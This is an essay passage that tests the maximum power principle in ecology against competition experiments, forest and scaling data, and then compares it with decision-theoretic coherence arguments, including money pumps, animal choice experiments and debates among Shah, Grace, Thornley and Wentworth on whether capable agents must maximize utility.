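The fraction of the available work that the engines together extract is 1 for a single engine, 0.67 for two, 0.53 for ten, and close to one half for a large number. Crowding thus moves the result from maximum efficiency toward maximum power, and up to half of the work that a sole user could have extracted is lost. This calculation ignores time. In a growing population, early offspring multiply sooner, which would favor some speed even in an engine that has its source to itself.

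Together, the models suggest when each outcome is likely:

- Selection raises power when many types draw on one source, each can adjust its rate, and a faster type does not pay for its speed in some other way.
- Selection raises efficiency when a type's descendants keep what it saves, as in a droplet, or when the supply is limited and newcomers can use only what others leave.
- Selection lowers the total output when a type can take resources from its rivals and uses them less productively.

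For the chemostat, the third condition can be stated exactly. Biomass equals yield times S − R*, so a winner with a lower R* still reduces the living mass if its yield is too low. Species A had a yield of 0.2 and would have needed at least 0.48 to match the biomass of species B. Yield does not affect which species wins, as long as the growth rates stay the same. An ecologist who knows only that A displaced B can infer that A persists at a lower sugar concentration, but not how much living mass the vessel has gained or lost.

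## 2006 to 2026: Tests in microcosms, forests and across species

The competition models predict winners from known growth curves. Ecologists have to measure whether real communities end up with the greatest power, and few have tried. Their results are hard to interpret because ordinary competition, temperature or simple arithmetic can often produce the pattern that the maximum power principle predicts.

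### Competition in laboratory vessels

Cai, Montague and Davis asked in 2006 whether aquatic microcosms, small water communities in laboratory vessels, would come to capture an energy source they had not used before. Lotka assumed this situation in 1922. But growth into an unused source has a simpler explanation than Odum's principle. If a few cells can live on the new source, they multiply because they have food and no competitors. Odum's principle is the stronger claim that the community ends up with the most useful power its constraints allow. An experimenter could test this by starting many microcosms with different species, mixing them in pairs, and seeing whether the community with more useful power takes over in each pair.

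In 2008, DeLong tested the principle against published experiments by Gause, Vandermeer, and Fox and Morin, in which pairs of protist species (single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*) competed. The paper's title states its conclusion, *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments*. In 2011, *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* counted both studies among only four that had tested predictions from principles of this kind.

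DeLong's result favors maximum power over other theories only where their predictions differ, and for protists that share a food supply the predictions are mostly the same. As in the chemostat, the species that can live on the lowest food level also takes up the most food, so the R* rule and a rule of maximum uptake predict the same winner.

The theories can also agree about coexistence. Gause found that *Paramecium bursaria*, which feeds near the bottom of the tube, can live alongside *Paramecium caudatum*, which feeds higher up. Suppose a tube receives 100 units of bacteria a day. One species alone would eat 50, the other alone would eat 60, and the two together would eat 90. Total intake is highest with both present, so the maximum power principle predicts coexistence. Ordinary competition theory predicts it too, because each species has food that the other can't easily reach.

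Whether the results support the principle also depends on how power is measured. In the chemostat, the winner had higher uptake but lower production, so the principle predicts the winner only if power means uptake.

Ju and DeAngelis point out that nearly all the evidence for the R* rule comes from microbial systems, mainly bacteria and plankton. Microbes in a vessel are therefore a poor choice for distinguishing the R* rule from the maximum power principle. Plants that recycle a scarce nutrient would be better, since the two rules can predict different winners there.

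Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, considers the simplest version of the principle a truism. If several microbes can grow on the same Petri dish, the one that uses the food fastest will outgrow the others, all else being equal. The principle is less obvious once the dish is full, because the fastest grower then also has to be the best competitor. Gianinetti thinks it usually isn't, and adds that ecologists often can't list all the alternatives in advance.

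Gianinetti's own definition does not solve the problem. Under it, the system that will dominate is the one that uses available energy fastest "while coping with trophic interactions and outcompeting alternative biosystems". A system that outcompetes its alternatives will dominate whatever its rate of energy use, so it is hard to see what observation could count against this definition.

### A forest on a mountainside

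Harris, Hall and Lugo (2013), in *A test of the maximum power hypothesis along an elevational gradient*, studied a forest in Puerto Rico that climbs from the coastal lowlands to more than 1,000 meters. They treated net production as useful power. Net production is the carbon that plants fix by photosynthesis minus the carbon they release in respiration. They defined efficiency as net production divided by gross production, the total carbon fixed.

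They expected lowland trees to fix a lot of carbon but lose much of it, because respiration speeds up in the heat. They expected trees on the cloudy summits to fix little and lose little, so net production should peak somewhere in between.

The team climbed into the canopy on ropes to measure gas exchange in 130 leaves of six tree species, and measured respiration in 64 trunks and 56 patches of soil. A computer model then combined these measurements with maps of sunlight, temperature and leaf area to estimate production across the whole forest. The efficiencies below are calculated from the model's results, which are in metric tons of carbon per hectare per year.

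| Elevation | Gross production | Net production | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| 450 meters | At most 38 | 24 | At least 63% |
| Highest | 11 | 6.5 | 59% |

Net production peaks at middle elevations, as Harris and colleagues predicted. Hall and McWhirter, who cite the study as evidence that maximum power guides the evolution of forests, put the peak at 800 meters. The estimates for the 13 sites where the team measured leaves also show a peak, but only one of those sites is in the lowlands, at 15 meters, because towns cover most of the coast. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this one point determines the shape of the curve through the measured sites. Within the model the peak is fairly secure, because changing the inputs for the lowland site by 10 percent changed its results by no more than 20 percent, while net production at 450 meters is three times that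 of the lowland site.

The evidence that efficiency is intermediate at the peak is weaker. At the 13 sites, efficiency was highest on the summits, but in the model's figures it is at least as high at 450 meters as on the summits. Harris and colleagues also give an average net production of 19 tons at 500 meters, which would put efficiency there at 50 percent or more. That estimate is consistent with an intermediate value but doesn't establish one.

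Temperature explains only part of the drop in respiration. The team found that leaf respiration rises by a factor of 1.76 for every 10 °C. If the air cools by 6 °C per 1,000 meters, a typical figure, the cooling over a 450-meter climb reduces respiration by about 14 percent. In the model, respiration falls by about half, from 27 tons in the lowlands to at most 14 tons where net production peaks. Most of the drop must come from differences in the forest itself, such as leaf area and the species present. The two main lowland species, for example, respire more per unit of trunk surface than the species higher up.

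This is awkward for the maximum power principle. If selection maximized net production at each elevation, trees that respire less should have taken over the lowlands, provided they can live there. But Harris and colleagues compared forests at different elevations, and the forest at 15 meters doesn't compete with the forest at 450 meters. Testing selection would mean planting trees from the middle of the mountain in the lowlands, and lowland trees higher up, and seeing whether those with greater net production take over.

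Harris and colleagues argue that ecologists should measure fitness by net energy, since defining the fit as those that survive makes "survival of the fittest" true by definition. This would remove the circularity. But they apply the measure to individuals, populations and ecosystems, and say that maximum power favors taller plants whenever the extra light yields more energy than the stem uses. In the invented wheat field, the taller plant gained more net energy than its neighbors, but the field's average net energy fell.

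A satellite study of a forest reserve in Russia also compared places, with a different result. Sandlersky and Krenke (2020), in *Solar Energy Transformation Strategies by Ecosystems of the Boreal Zone*, used 20 cloudless images taken between 1986 and 2009. They estimated exergy for each patch of ground from the difference between the spectra of incoming and reflected sunlight.

Exergy rose to a maximum only during succession, over several hundred years. Over several thousand years, forests, meadows and bogs have persisted side by side while using sunlight differently. Forests have the highest exergy, meadows are most productive in summer, and bogs stay productive all year by responding quickly to changes in temperature and moisture. Sandlersky and Krenke conclude that evolution has moved toward higher productivity and lower water use rather than toward maximum exergy.

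Their finding that different strategies last is better supported than their conclusion about evolution, which they infer from present-day communities. Their measure of exergy also rises when plants evaporate more water, which, as with Lotka's wheat, need not mean more growth. The result is therefore stronger evidence against maximum energy flux than against Odum's principle of useful power.

### What to expect without any optimization

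To resolve such ambiguities, the null model paper proposes that, before attributing a pattern in energy use to selection, ecologists calculate how often it would appear by chance among all the states the constraints allow.

Its example is a population of mammals weighing about 100 grams each, divided into ten age classes. A computer assigns each class a random survival rate and each mature class a random birth rate. It keeps only the combinations in which births exactly replace deaths and the population uses energy at a fixed total rate. For each of these, it calculates how much of that energy the animals dissipate as heat.

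The procedure does not favor any level of dissipation, yet dissipation among the random populations has a sharp lower limit and a long tail of higher values. Populations with similar survival rates also dissipate energy at similar rates. Similar dissipation among species with similar lives therefore need not indicate a common optimum.

To find evidence of optimization, the ecologist would compare a real population with the random ones. If the real population dissipated more than 990 of 1,000 random ones did, chance would be a poor explanation. If its dissipation were among the most common values, there would be no reason to think that selection had acted on dissipation.

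The example does not test Lotka's claim, because every population in the comparison has the same total energy flux. Testing whether the flux itself is at a maximum would require an independent estimate of the highest flux the surroundings allow. If a real population is not at the optimum, either the principle or the list of constraints may be wrong. The paper suggests starting with a few general constraints and adding more if the test fails. But enough constraints would make nearly any population a maximum, which is also the problem with Lotka's clause about constraints.

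The same check applies to energy scaling, the regular change in energy use with body size. A consistent trend across species from bacteria to whales supports an optimization principle only if the trend would rarely appear without optimization. Some of these patterns arise because populations neither grow nor shrink forever.

### Species of very different power

Small organisms produce new biomass much faster, gram for gram, than large ones. If high power decided which species last, it would be hard to explain why there are still elephants. Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy*, answer that large organisms make up for low power by living longer. They define energetic fitness as

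E = G·B·Q·F

where G is the generation time, B is the biomass produced each year per gram of body, Q is the energy in a gram of biomass, and F is the fraction of the biomass produced that ends up in offspring that survive to reproduce.

They compiled generation times for about 2,000 kinds of organism and production rates for about 1,700. With body mass M as dry weight in grams, the fitted lines are G = 3.0·M^0.25 years and B = 2.54·M^(−0.25) per year. Doubling the exponent of one would require doubling that of the other, but as fitted, mass cancels out of the product:

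| Dry body mass | Generation time | Biomass made per gram each year | Biomass made per gram in a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 g | 0.3 years | 25.4 g | 7.6 g |
| 1 g | 3 years | 2.54 g | 7.6 g |
| 10 kg | 30 years | 0.25 g | 7.6 g |

Q is also nearly constant, at about 22.4 kilojoules per gram. If F is the same for all species, each gram of parent therefore passes on the same amount of energy per generation. Brown and colleagues call this the equal fitness paradigm.

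Part of the paradigm is true by definition. In a population of constant size, each gram of parent is replaced by one gram of surviving offspring, whatever the species. Brown and colleagues say so, and they calculate F from that assumption as 1/7.6, or 0.13. In a later review, *Universal rules of life* (2021), Burger, Hou and colleagues grant that the paradigm "may seem tautological".

The finding that G and B change with size in opposite ways is empirical. A species that produces 100 grams of offspring per gram of parent and loses 99 of them would also have a constant population, but real species seem to cluster around a much smaller figure. As independent checks, Brown and colleagues estimate F at about 0.15 for sockeye salmon and 0.5 for a microbe that divides in two and loses one of the two cells.

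They call a range of 0.1 to 0.5 minuscule beside the 20 orders of magnitude in body mass. The range is small across life as a whole but large for selection, because a type that leaves 1 percent more descendants per generation than its rival doubles its relative numbers in about 70 generations. The data also scatter widely around both lines, and the line for generation time includes only two kinds of phytoplankton and no bacteria, so it provides little evidence about the smallest organisms.

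Even so, the pattern is a problem for any claim that the more powerful species must prevail. The fitted production rate per gram changes 100,000-fold over 20 orders of magnitude in mass, and species persist across that whole range. Species with very different efficiencies also persist. Brown and colleagues estimate that about 18 percent of the energy salmon assimilate becomes biomass, compared with about 4.5 percent for mammals, which use most of theirs to stay warm.

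A defender of the principle can answer that bacteria and elephants hardly compete with each other, and that selection mostly happens among similar organisms. That is a good reply, but it limits the principle to organisms that compete for the same resource.

Equal fitness per generation also does not mean equal success when populations are growing. Suppose two types each leave 10 percent more offspring than they need to replace themselves, but one has a generation time of one year and the other of three. The first grows at about 9.5 percent a year and the second at 3.2 percent. Fast producers have the advantage after a fire or on a newly formed island, and lose it when the population levels off.

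### When power and efficiency rise together

Odum and Pinkerton thought that living systems have to trade efficiency for power. Glazier (2024), in *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, reviewed the evidence and found few clear examples of this trade-off. These include the Puerto Rico study and the water flea *Daphnia*, which assimilates a smaller share of its food when it eats faster. Glazier found many more cases in which power and efficiency rise together, including growing microbes, farm animals and lactating rodents. Several studies also find that net production is a constant share of gross production across forests, which would mean there is no trade-off.

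Upkeep explains many of these cases. Suppose an animal uses 50 units of food a day to stay alive and turns 60 percent of the rest into growth.

| Food eaten per day | Growth | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 20% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 200 | 90 | 45% |

An animal becomes more efficient as it grows faster because it spreads the same upkeep over more growth. Glazier therefore expects power and efficiency to trade off mainly when organisms take in resources, and to rise together when they use resources they have already taken in.

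Glazier presents a "maximum efficiency principle" alongside Odum's maximum power principle. Under the efficiency principle, efficiency peaks at an intermediate power, as a car's fuel efficiency peaks at a moderate speed. At low speeds most of the fuel goes to keeping the engine running, and at high speeds friction and air resistance waste more of it.

The two principles describe different points on one curve, as in the linear machine with upkeep, so the evolutionary question is whether organisms operate at either point.

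Glazier suggests that many organisms work at neither maximum power nor maximum efficiency. High speed may itself be harmful, and if selection removes organisms that exceed some limit, the survivors will remain on the rising part of the curve, where efficiency still increases with power. Feeding experiments offer some support. In several animals, efficiency rises with food intake at a decreasing rate, and in some it falls at the highest rations.

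This makes the maximum efficiency principle hard to refute, because it is compatible with a rise, a fall or a hump. Many of the correlations Glazier collects also compare different species, or the same organisms under better and worse conditions. Richer water lets bacteria grow both faster and more efficiently, but this doesn't show what happens to efficiency when a bacterium speeds up in the same water. Better equipment can likewise raise both power and efficiency, as in the higher-conductance machine, although each machine still has a trade-off between them. The review refutes the claim that fast organisms must be wasteful, but doesn't establish where each organism operates on its own trade-off curve.

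Glazier also disagrees with the equal fitness paradigm. He treats productive power as a measure of a species' fitness and concludes that fitness differs with body size. Brown and colleagues treat power as only one component of fitness, along with generation time. Part of the disagreement is about what "fitness" means, since small species produce faster per gram and large ones take longer to replace themselves.

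### The historical rise in energy capture

Hall and McWhirter find what they call powerful evidence for maximum power in the history of life and of human societies. They cite a study in which Lenton and colleagues describe six energy revolutions and try to estimate how much each one added to the energy supply of the biosphere or of human societies. The first three are the origins of photosynthesis that does not release oxygen, photosynthesis that does, and photosynthesis in cells with a nucleus. The last three are the use of fire by humans, farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

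The increases fit Lotka's expectation that life will tap unused energy. But a list of revolutions in energy capture includes only increases by design, so it does not test that expectation. Total energy use can also rise without any selection for power.

Suppose 1,000 lineages each start with one unit of energy use. In every period, each lineage is equally likely to double or halve its use, and all of them survive. After ten periods, the total is on average about nine times its starting value, and about one lineage uses 1,024 units. The total grows without selection because a doubling adds more than a halving takes away. Showing that selection for power drove the actual increase in energy use over the history of life would therefore require evidence that high-energy lineages lasted longer or split more often than others.

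*Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* offers another explanation, in which the great expansions were races to be first to tap abundant unused energy. A lineage that invents a way to tap a new source gains a temporary monopoly, because its early start keeps others from evolving into the same role. The maximum power principle predicts that a later, more powerful rival will displace the pioneer, but on this view the pioneer may hold its place for a long time.

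The blog essay *The Small and the Big* argues that life has lasted about four billion years because it did not follow the maximum power principle. According to the essay, living things use similar amounts of power per unit of live mass, and living systems that did follow the principle destroyed their surroundings and died out. It warns that humans may do the same.

The claim about similar power is hard to reconcile with the fits of Brown and colleagues, which imply a 100,000-fold range in production per gram, although the essay is about total power use and they measured production. The argument about persistence rests largely on one species, humans, whose period of high power use has not ended. It does point to a gap in the historical evidence, since lineages that exhausted their resources and died out may have left little trace.

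The oldest of the six revolutions is a small test of whether organisms that capture more power displace their rivals. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen uses water, which is nearly everywhere, so it made far more of the planet's sunlight usable than the older kinds did, which need scarcer substances such as hydrogen sulfide. Bacteria that use the older kinds still live in places such as the lower layers of some lakes, where light reaches water that contains sulfide but little oxygen.

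## 1944 to 2026: Coherence arguments for utility maximizers compared with the energy argument

To show that a forest or a microbe maximizes power, an ecologist has to measure an energy flow and find out whether it could have been larger. Coherence arguments in decision theory are based on an agent's preferences and don't require this measurement. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will give up things it values and get nothing in return, so a capable agent will behave like a maximizer, whatever it wants.

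### The utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1944 book Lotka cited, asked when a set of numbers can describe an agent's choices among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance of corn and a 40 percent chance of rice. They published the proof in the second edition of 1947. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the result in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

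- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when the alternative outcome, Z, is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

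Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a swan likes corn best, reeds second and rice least, and we assign corn a utility of 1 and rice a utility of 0. If the swan finds a 60 percent chance of corn, with rice otherwise, as good as reeds for certain, then reeds have a utility of 0.6. The swan will choose reeds over an even chance of corn or rice, because 0.5 is less than 0.6, but it will choose a 70 percent chance of corn over reeds. Utilities of 100, 60 and 0 would predict the same choices, so the scale has no natural unit, just as an animal's choices did not reveal the size of Lotka's constant c.

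The theorem does not connect utility with energy. A swan that prefers a certain 1,000 kilojoules to an even chance of 2,500 or nothing gives up an average of 250 kilojoules, but it can still maximize expected utility. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* points out that economists use the utility function as a mathematical tool for describing choices and do not take the maximizing literally.

### Paying to go in circles

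The theorem also doesn't cover losses, which come from a separate argument, the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers corn to reeds, reeds to rice and rice to corn, and will pay one coin for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with rice and 30 coins, and a trader offers it one swap after another.

| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rice and 1 coin | Reeds | 29 |
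| 2 | Reeds and 1 coin | Corn | 28 |
| 3 | Corn and 1 coin | Rice | 27 |

After 30 swaps the agent has the rice it started with and no coins. It preferred making each swap to refusing it, but by its own standards it is worse off than if it had refused them all.

Circular preferences can waste resources even when no trader exploits them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone with circular preferences among cities, who wastes time and money on taxi rides between them. An animal that kept moving among three feeding sites in the same way would burn its fat.

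The money-pump argument rules out circular preferences in an agent that will pay for every swap and doesn't learn from the result. It doesn't establish what the agent should prefer. Yudkowsky points out that there are six consistent ways to rank three things, and an agent with any of them avoids paying to go in circles. A swan that always took the least nourishing food couldn't be money-pumped, but it might starve.

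### An exploiter and a rival

The energy argument and the coherence argument both say that some pressure removes everything except maximizers. They differ in almost every other respect:

| | Coherence argument | Energy argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | A trader, or the agent's own wasted effort | A rival that multiplies faster |
| Quantity maximized | Expected utility, on any scale that fits the agent's choices | Energy flux or useful power, in watts |
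| What success would show | Choices that fit a utility function | A flow as large as the constraints allow |
| If the pressure is absent | Circular preferences do no harm | Less powerful types persist |

The coherence argument requires consistent choices but allows any goal. The energy argument specifies the goal, maximum power, without requiring consistency, and it can apply even to a field of wheat, which makes no choices. Neither argument shows how a system works internally.

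The two arguments also differ in what counts as a loss. In the coherence arguments, a money pump harms an agent by the agent's own standards, while in the energy argument a rival harms it by lowering its share of the next generation. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick loses its own brood, although its preference for feeding whatever begs most loudly in its nest may be consistent.

A consistent animal can therefore lose to an inconsistent one. The swan divides 100 units of energy between warming its eggs (x) and guarding them (y), with r = 2√x + √y. A type that always splits its energy evenly is consistent, and its r is 21.2. Another type overvalues warming on some days and undervalues it on others, so it alternates between splits of 90/10 and 70/30. If r is the average over the days, this type reaches 22.2 and displaces the consistent one. A third type that always chose 80/20 would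 beat both, with 22.4. The even split falls about six times as far short of that maximum as the alternating type does.

Joining the two arguments requires showing that survivors have consistent preferences, that these preferences value things in proportion to their marginal effect on the population growth rate r, as in Lotka's account, and that r rises with energy capture. The money pump argument bears only on the first claim, which experiments on animals have tested directly.

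### Bees, jays and a slime mold

If an animal gives each food a fixed value, its choices will be transitive. Sharoni Shafir tested this with honeybees by offering pairs of artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and tube depth. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports that some bees had intransitive preferences. The choices of twelve others could be explained either by a fixed value for each flower or by a comparison of the two flowers on offer.

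The ecologist Thomas Waite tested twelve wild gray jays, which store food for the winter, in a park in Ontario. Each jay chose between two wire tubes that held raisins at different depths. Going deeper into a tube presumably felt more dangerous. Every bird made 50 choices for each pair of options:

| Choice | Average share that took the first option |
|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
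| 2 raisins at 42 cm, or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

All twelve jays leaned toward the first option in the first two rows. If each option had a fixed value for them, they would have preferred one raisin to three at least as strongly as they preferred two to three, but none did. Waite suggested that the jays may follow a simple rule of taking the safer option unless the other offers a much larger reward.

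The experiment is strong evidence against fixed values but weak evidence for a full circle of preferences. Three jays chose three raisins over one more often than expected by chance, but none of those results survived a correction for the number of tests. Most of the birds had no clear preference between the two options. They could still be vulnerable to a money pump, because a jay that gives something up to move from three raisins to two, and again from two to one, might then accept a free swap back to three.

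Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found a different kind of inconsistency in the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a brainless single cell that spreads toward food. In their experiment, as described in Discover magazine, the mold had to choose between a richer oatmeal disc under bright light, which harms it, and a poorer disc in the dark. It chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third, even poorer disc in the dark, about 80 percent of the molds went to the better dark disc and about 20 percent to the bright one. This breaks a rule that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a poor third option should not change the preference between the other two.

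*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays* (2002) reports a similar effect, in which adding an unattractive option made both species more likely to choose whichever original option resembled it. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* preferred one odor to another by about two to one, but reversed that preference by about the same ratio when a third odor was present, although only about 10 percent of the worms went to the third. The study attributes such effects to the way one odor alters a sensory neuron's response to another.

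Some other animals choose more consistently. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are in some situations immune to the effect found in slime molds. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, found no violations of transitivity, although the set of options affected how strongly the birds preferred one to another. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from a set of inbred lines in a consistent order and had more offspring as a result.

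The mixed results fit the explanation that animals choose less consistently when errors matter less to them. The slime mold had no preference between the first two discs, so by its own standards it lost little by shifting from one to the other. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* supports this explanation, since monkeys chose among foods more consistently when they were hungry and food mattered more to them. But chance alone produces some circles. An animal that flips a coin for each pair of three foods will go in a circle a quarter of the time, and the monkeys usually chose only twice from each pair. Sated monkeys may not have cared which food they got, and so may have chosen partly by chance.

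Some inconsistency may also come from the experiment. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that a food's value depends partly on the animal's condition. A third option that leaves a starling better fed can change its choice between the other two even if its preferences are consistent.

### Consistent, but not about energy

An animal can choose consistently without maximizing energy. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms dividing their time between two streams of bacteria behaved as if they maximized a utility function. The experimenters varied the density of each stream, which has the same effect as changing a food's price, and checked whether one ranking of meals could explain all the choices.

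The study then tested what the worms might be maximizing. To get the most food, they should have fed only in the denser stream, and to get the most high-quality food, only in the stream that contained it. They split their time between the two. Growth was a better candidate, because worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the other. The better food is therefore worth only 16 percent more for growth. A worm maximizing growth should switch entirely to the other stream once it is more than 16 percent denser, but the worms did not do this.

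These worms pass the test for a utility function, but three obvious versions of the energy argument fail. The growth model is simple and leaves out the worms' possible need for a mixture of nutrients. Still, the result shows why evidence of consistent choice can't substitute for evidence of maximum power.

### When maximizing energy looks irrational

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can still make choices that violate transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because a food the animal passes over may or may not still be there when it finishes eating the one it chose.

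An invented example shows how this works. A forager has ten minutes. Ordinary food brings it 1 unit of energy a minute, and it has just found two of these three better items:

| Item | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The total energy it collects depends on which item it eats first:

| Items found | Total if it starts with the first | Total if it starts with the second |
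|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 15 |
| B and C | 15 | 16 |
| A and C | 20 | 16 |

The best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C, the same cycle that BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* gives in its account of the 2014 model. Item A is the least valuable of the three when eaten alone, but it takes so little time that C is still there afterward, while starting with C means losing A.

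The University of Bristol's summary *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares an animal to a small developer who renovates one house at a time. If only houses A and B are for sale, B may be the better purchase. Adding a third house may make A the best purchase, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

The circle in the forager's choices depends on items that may or may not still be available later. If every item the forager passed over vanished at once, it would get 14 units from A, 15 from B and 16 from C, and its choices would be transitive. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* makes the same point about the 2014 model and gives another model where reversals increase expected value without this condition.

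No trader could exploit the forager as a money pump. Its choices look circular only if an observer treats "A" as the same option in every pair, when choosing A means A alone in one pair and A followed by C in another. The forager ranks its options consistently when each is described by its total. The 2014 result therefore shows that an observer who describes the options wrongly can mistake a maximizer for an incoherent agent, not that selection favors agents without a utility function.

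### Any behavior fits some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the coherence argument has little content because options can be redescribed at will. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's argument before answering it. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever an agent actually does in each situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far, and 0 to everything else. Every agent maximizes a function of this kind, including a robot that twitches on the ground.

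The same reasoning applies to the money pump. An agent that spends 30 coins to end up with its original rice may have wanted exactly that series of swaps, as a tourist may want to fly to Paris and back. The four conditions allow such preferences. Shah concluded that coherence alone doesn't show that an AI system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, such as gathering resources across many situations, though he agreed that there may be other good reasons to expect it.

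The maximum power principle also becomes empty when its defenders decide what counts as useful after seeing which type survives. They have to define it beforehand, just as an experimenter testing for coherence has to fix the list of options before watching what the agent chooses.

Grace accepts that any behavior is possible for some coherent agent but gives two reasons why coherence still matters. First, an argument can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, which an observer can't invent. Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit there. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look alike, but the second will probably move once the couple agree.

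Grace's other example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. If the assistant cares about memberships and money, it has a reason to change its behavior.

According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can act in three ways. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may reform them, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Grace works out the first and expects the other two to be similar. In animals they differ from the first, because a swan doesn't check its preferences for conflicts, and competition favors a higher r, so consistency helps only insofar as it raises r.

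The pressure also seems to be weak, as Grace admits. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain million dollars over a gamble that offers a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. These choices violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both. People still choose this way after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

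Natural selection limits Shah's trick in one way, because an animal that valued walking in circles for its own sake would have fewer descendants. Training that scores an AI system on its results should likewise remove a preference for pointless swaps. In both cases the pressure comes from a measure outside the agent, either the number of descendants or the training score, and the requirement that preferences be consistent adds little.

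### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's objection concerns the first condition, completeness. Suppose a person must choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness. No utility function can describe such preferences, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, and adding the dollar would then make the egg's utility higher.

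The standard money pump for completeness starts with an agent that has an egg. The agent may swap the egg for an album because it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it doesn't prefer the album to that either. This leaves it strictly worse off than when it started.

But the agent's preferences never force it to make both swaps. It can follow Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it will then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences.

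Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else accept avoidable losses. Writers on AI cite several theorems for this claim, but those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about losses. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but the arguments for the last three assume completeness.

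In the discussion below the essay, Shah replied with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on each move from one state of the world to another. If no series of moves that returns to its starting point takes money from the agent, then its prices can't imply circular preferences. Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every move already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah answered that few people state every assumption when they describe a theorem in words. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over how misleading earlier writers had been.

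Thornley is right on the mathematics, and this weakens the case for expecting every advanced AI system to be a utility maximizer. But his rule does less to protect an agent from rivals. A swan with a preferential gap between warm eggs and safe ones might choose any split from 60/40 to 90/10, and Thornley's rule would keep it from ever losing by its own standards. Its r would still vary between 21.8 and 22.4, and a type that always chose 80/20 would slowly displace it. Warmth and safety both affect r even if the swan has no common scale for them, so competition can favor complete preferences where a money-pump argument can't.

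### From avoidable losses to selection

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2021) proposed looking for results that address selection directly. A selection theorem would describe the kinds of agent that tend to come out of a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition across a broad class of environments. *Selection Theorems* observes that coherence theorems do not do this. They show only that some other strategy is better, and that selection should therefore favor it, "all else equal".

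That phrase leaves unstated some of the conditions that caused problems for Lotka's argument, and it depends on the assumption that the machinery behind the better strategy uses less energy than it saves. Wentworth also describes a result that fits Thornley's agents. An agent with internal memory can avoid losses without having a single utility function. It may have several, and follow any strategy that can't be improved on one of them without doing worse on another.

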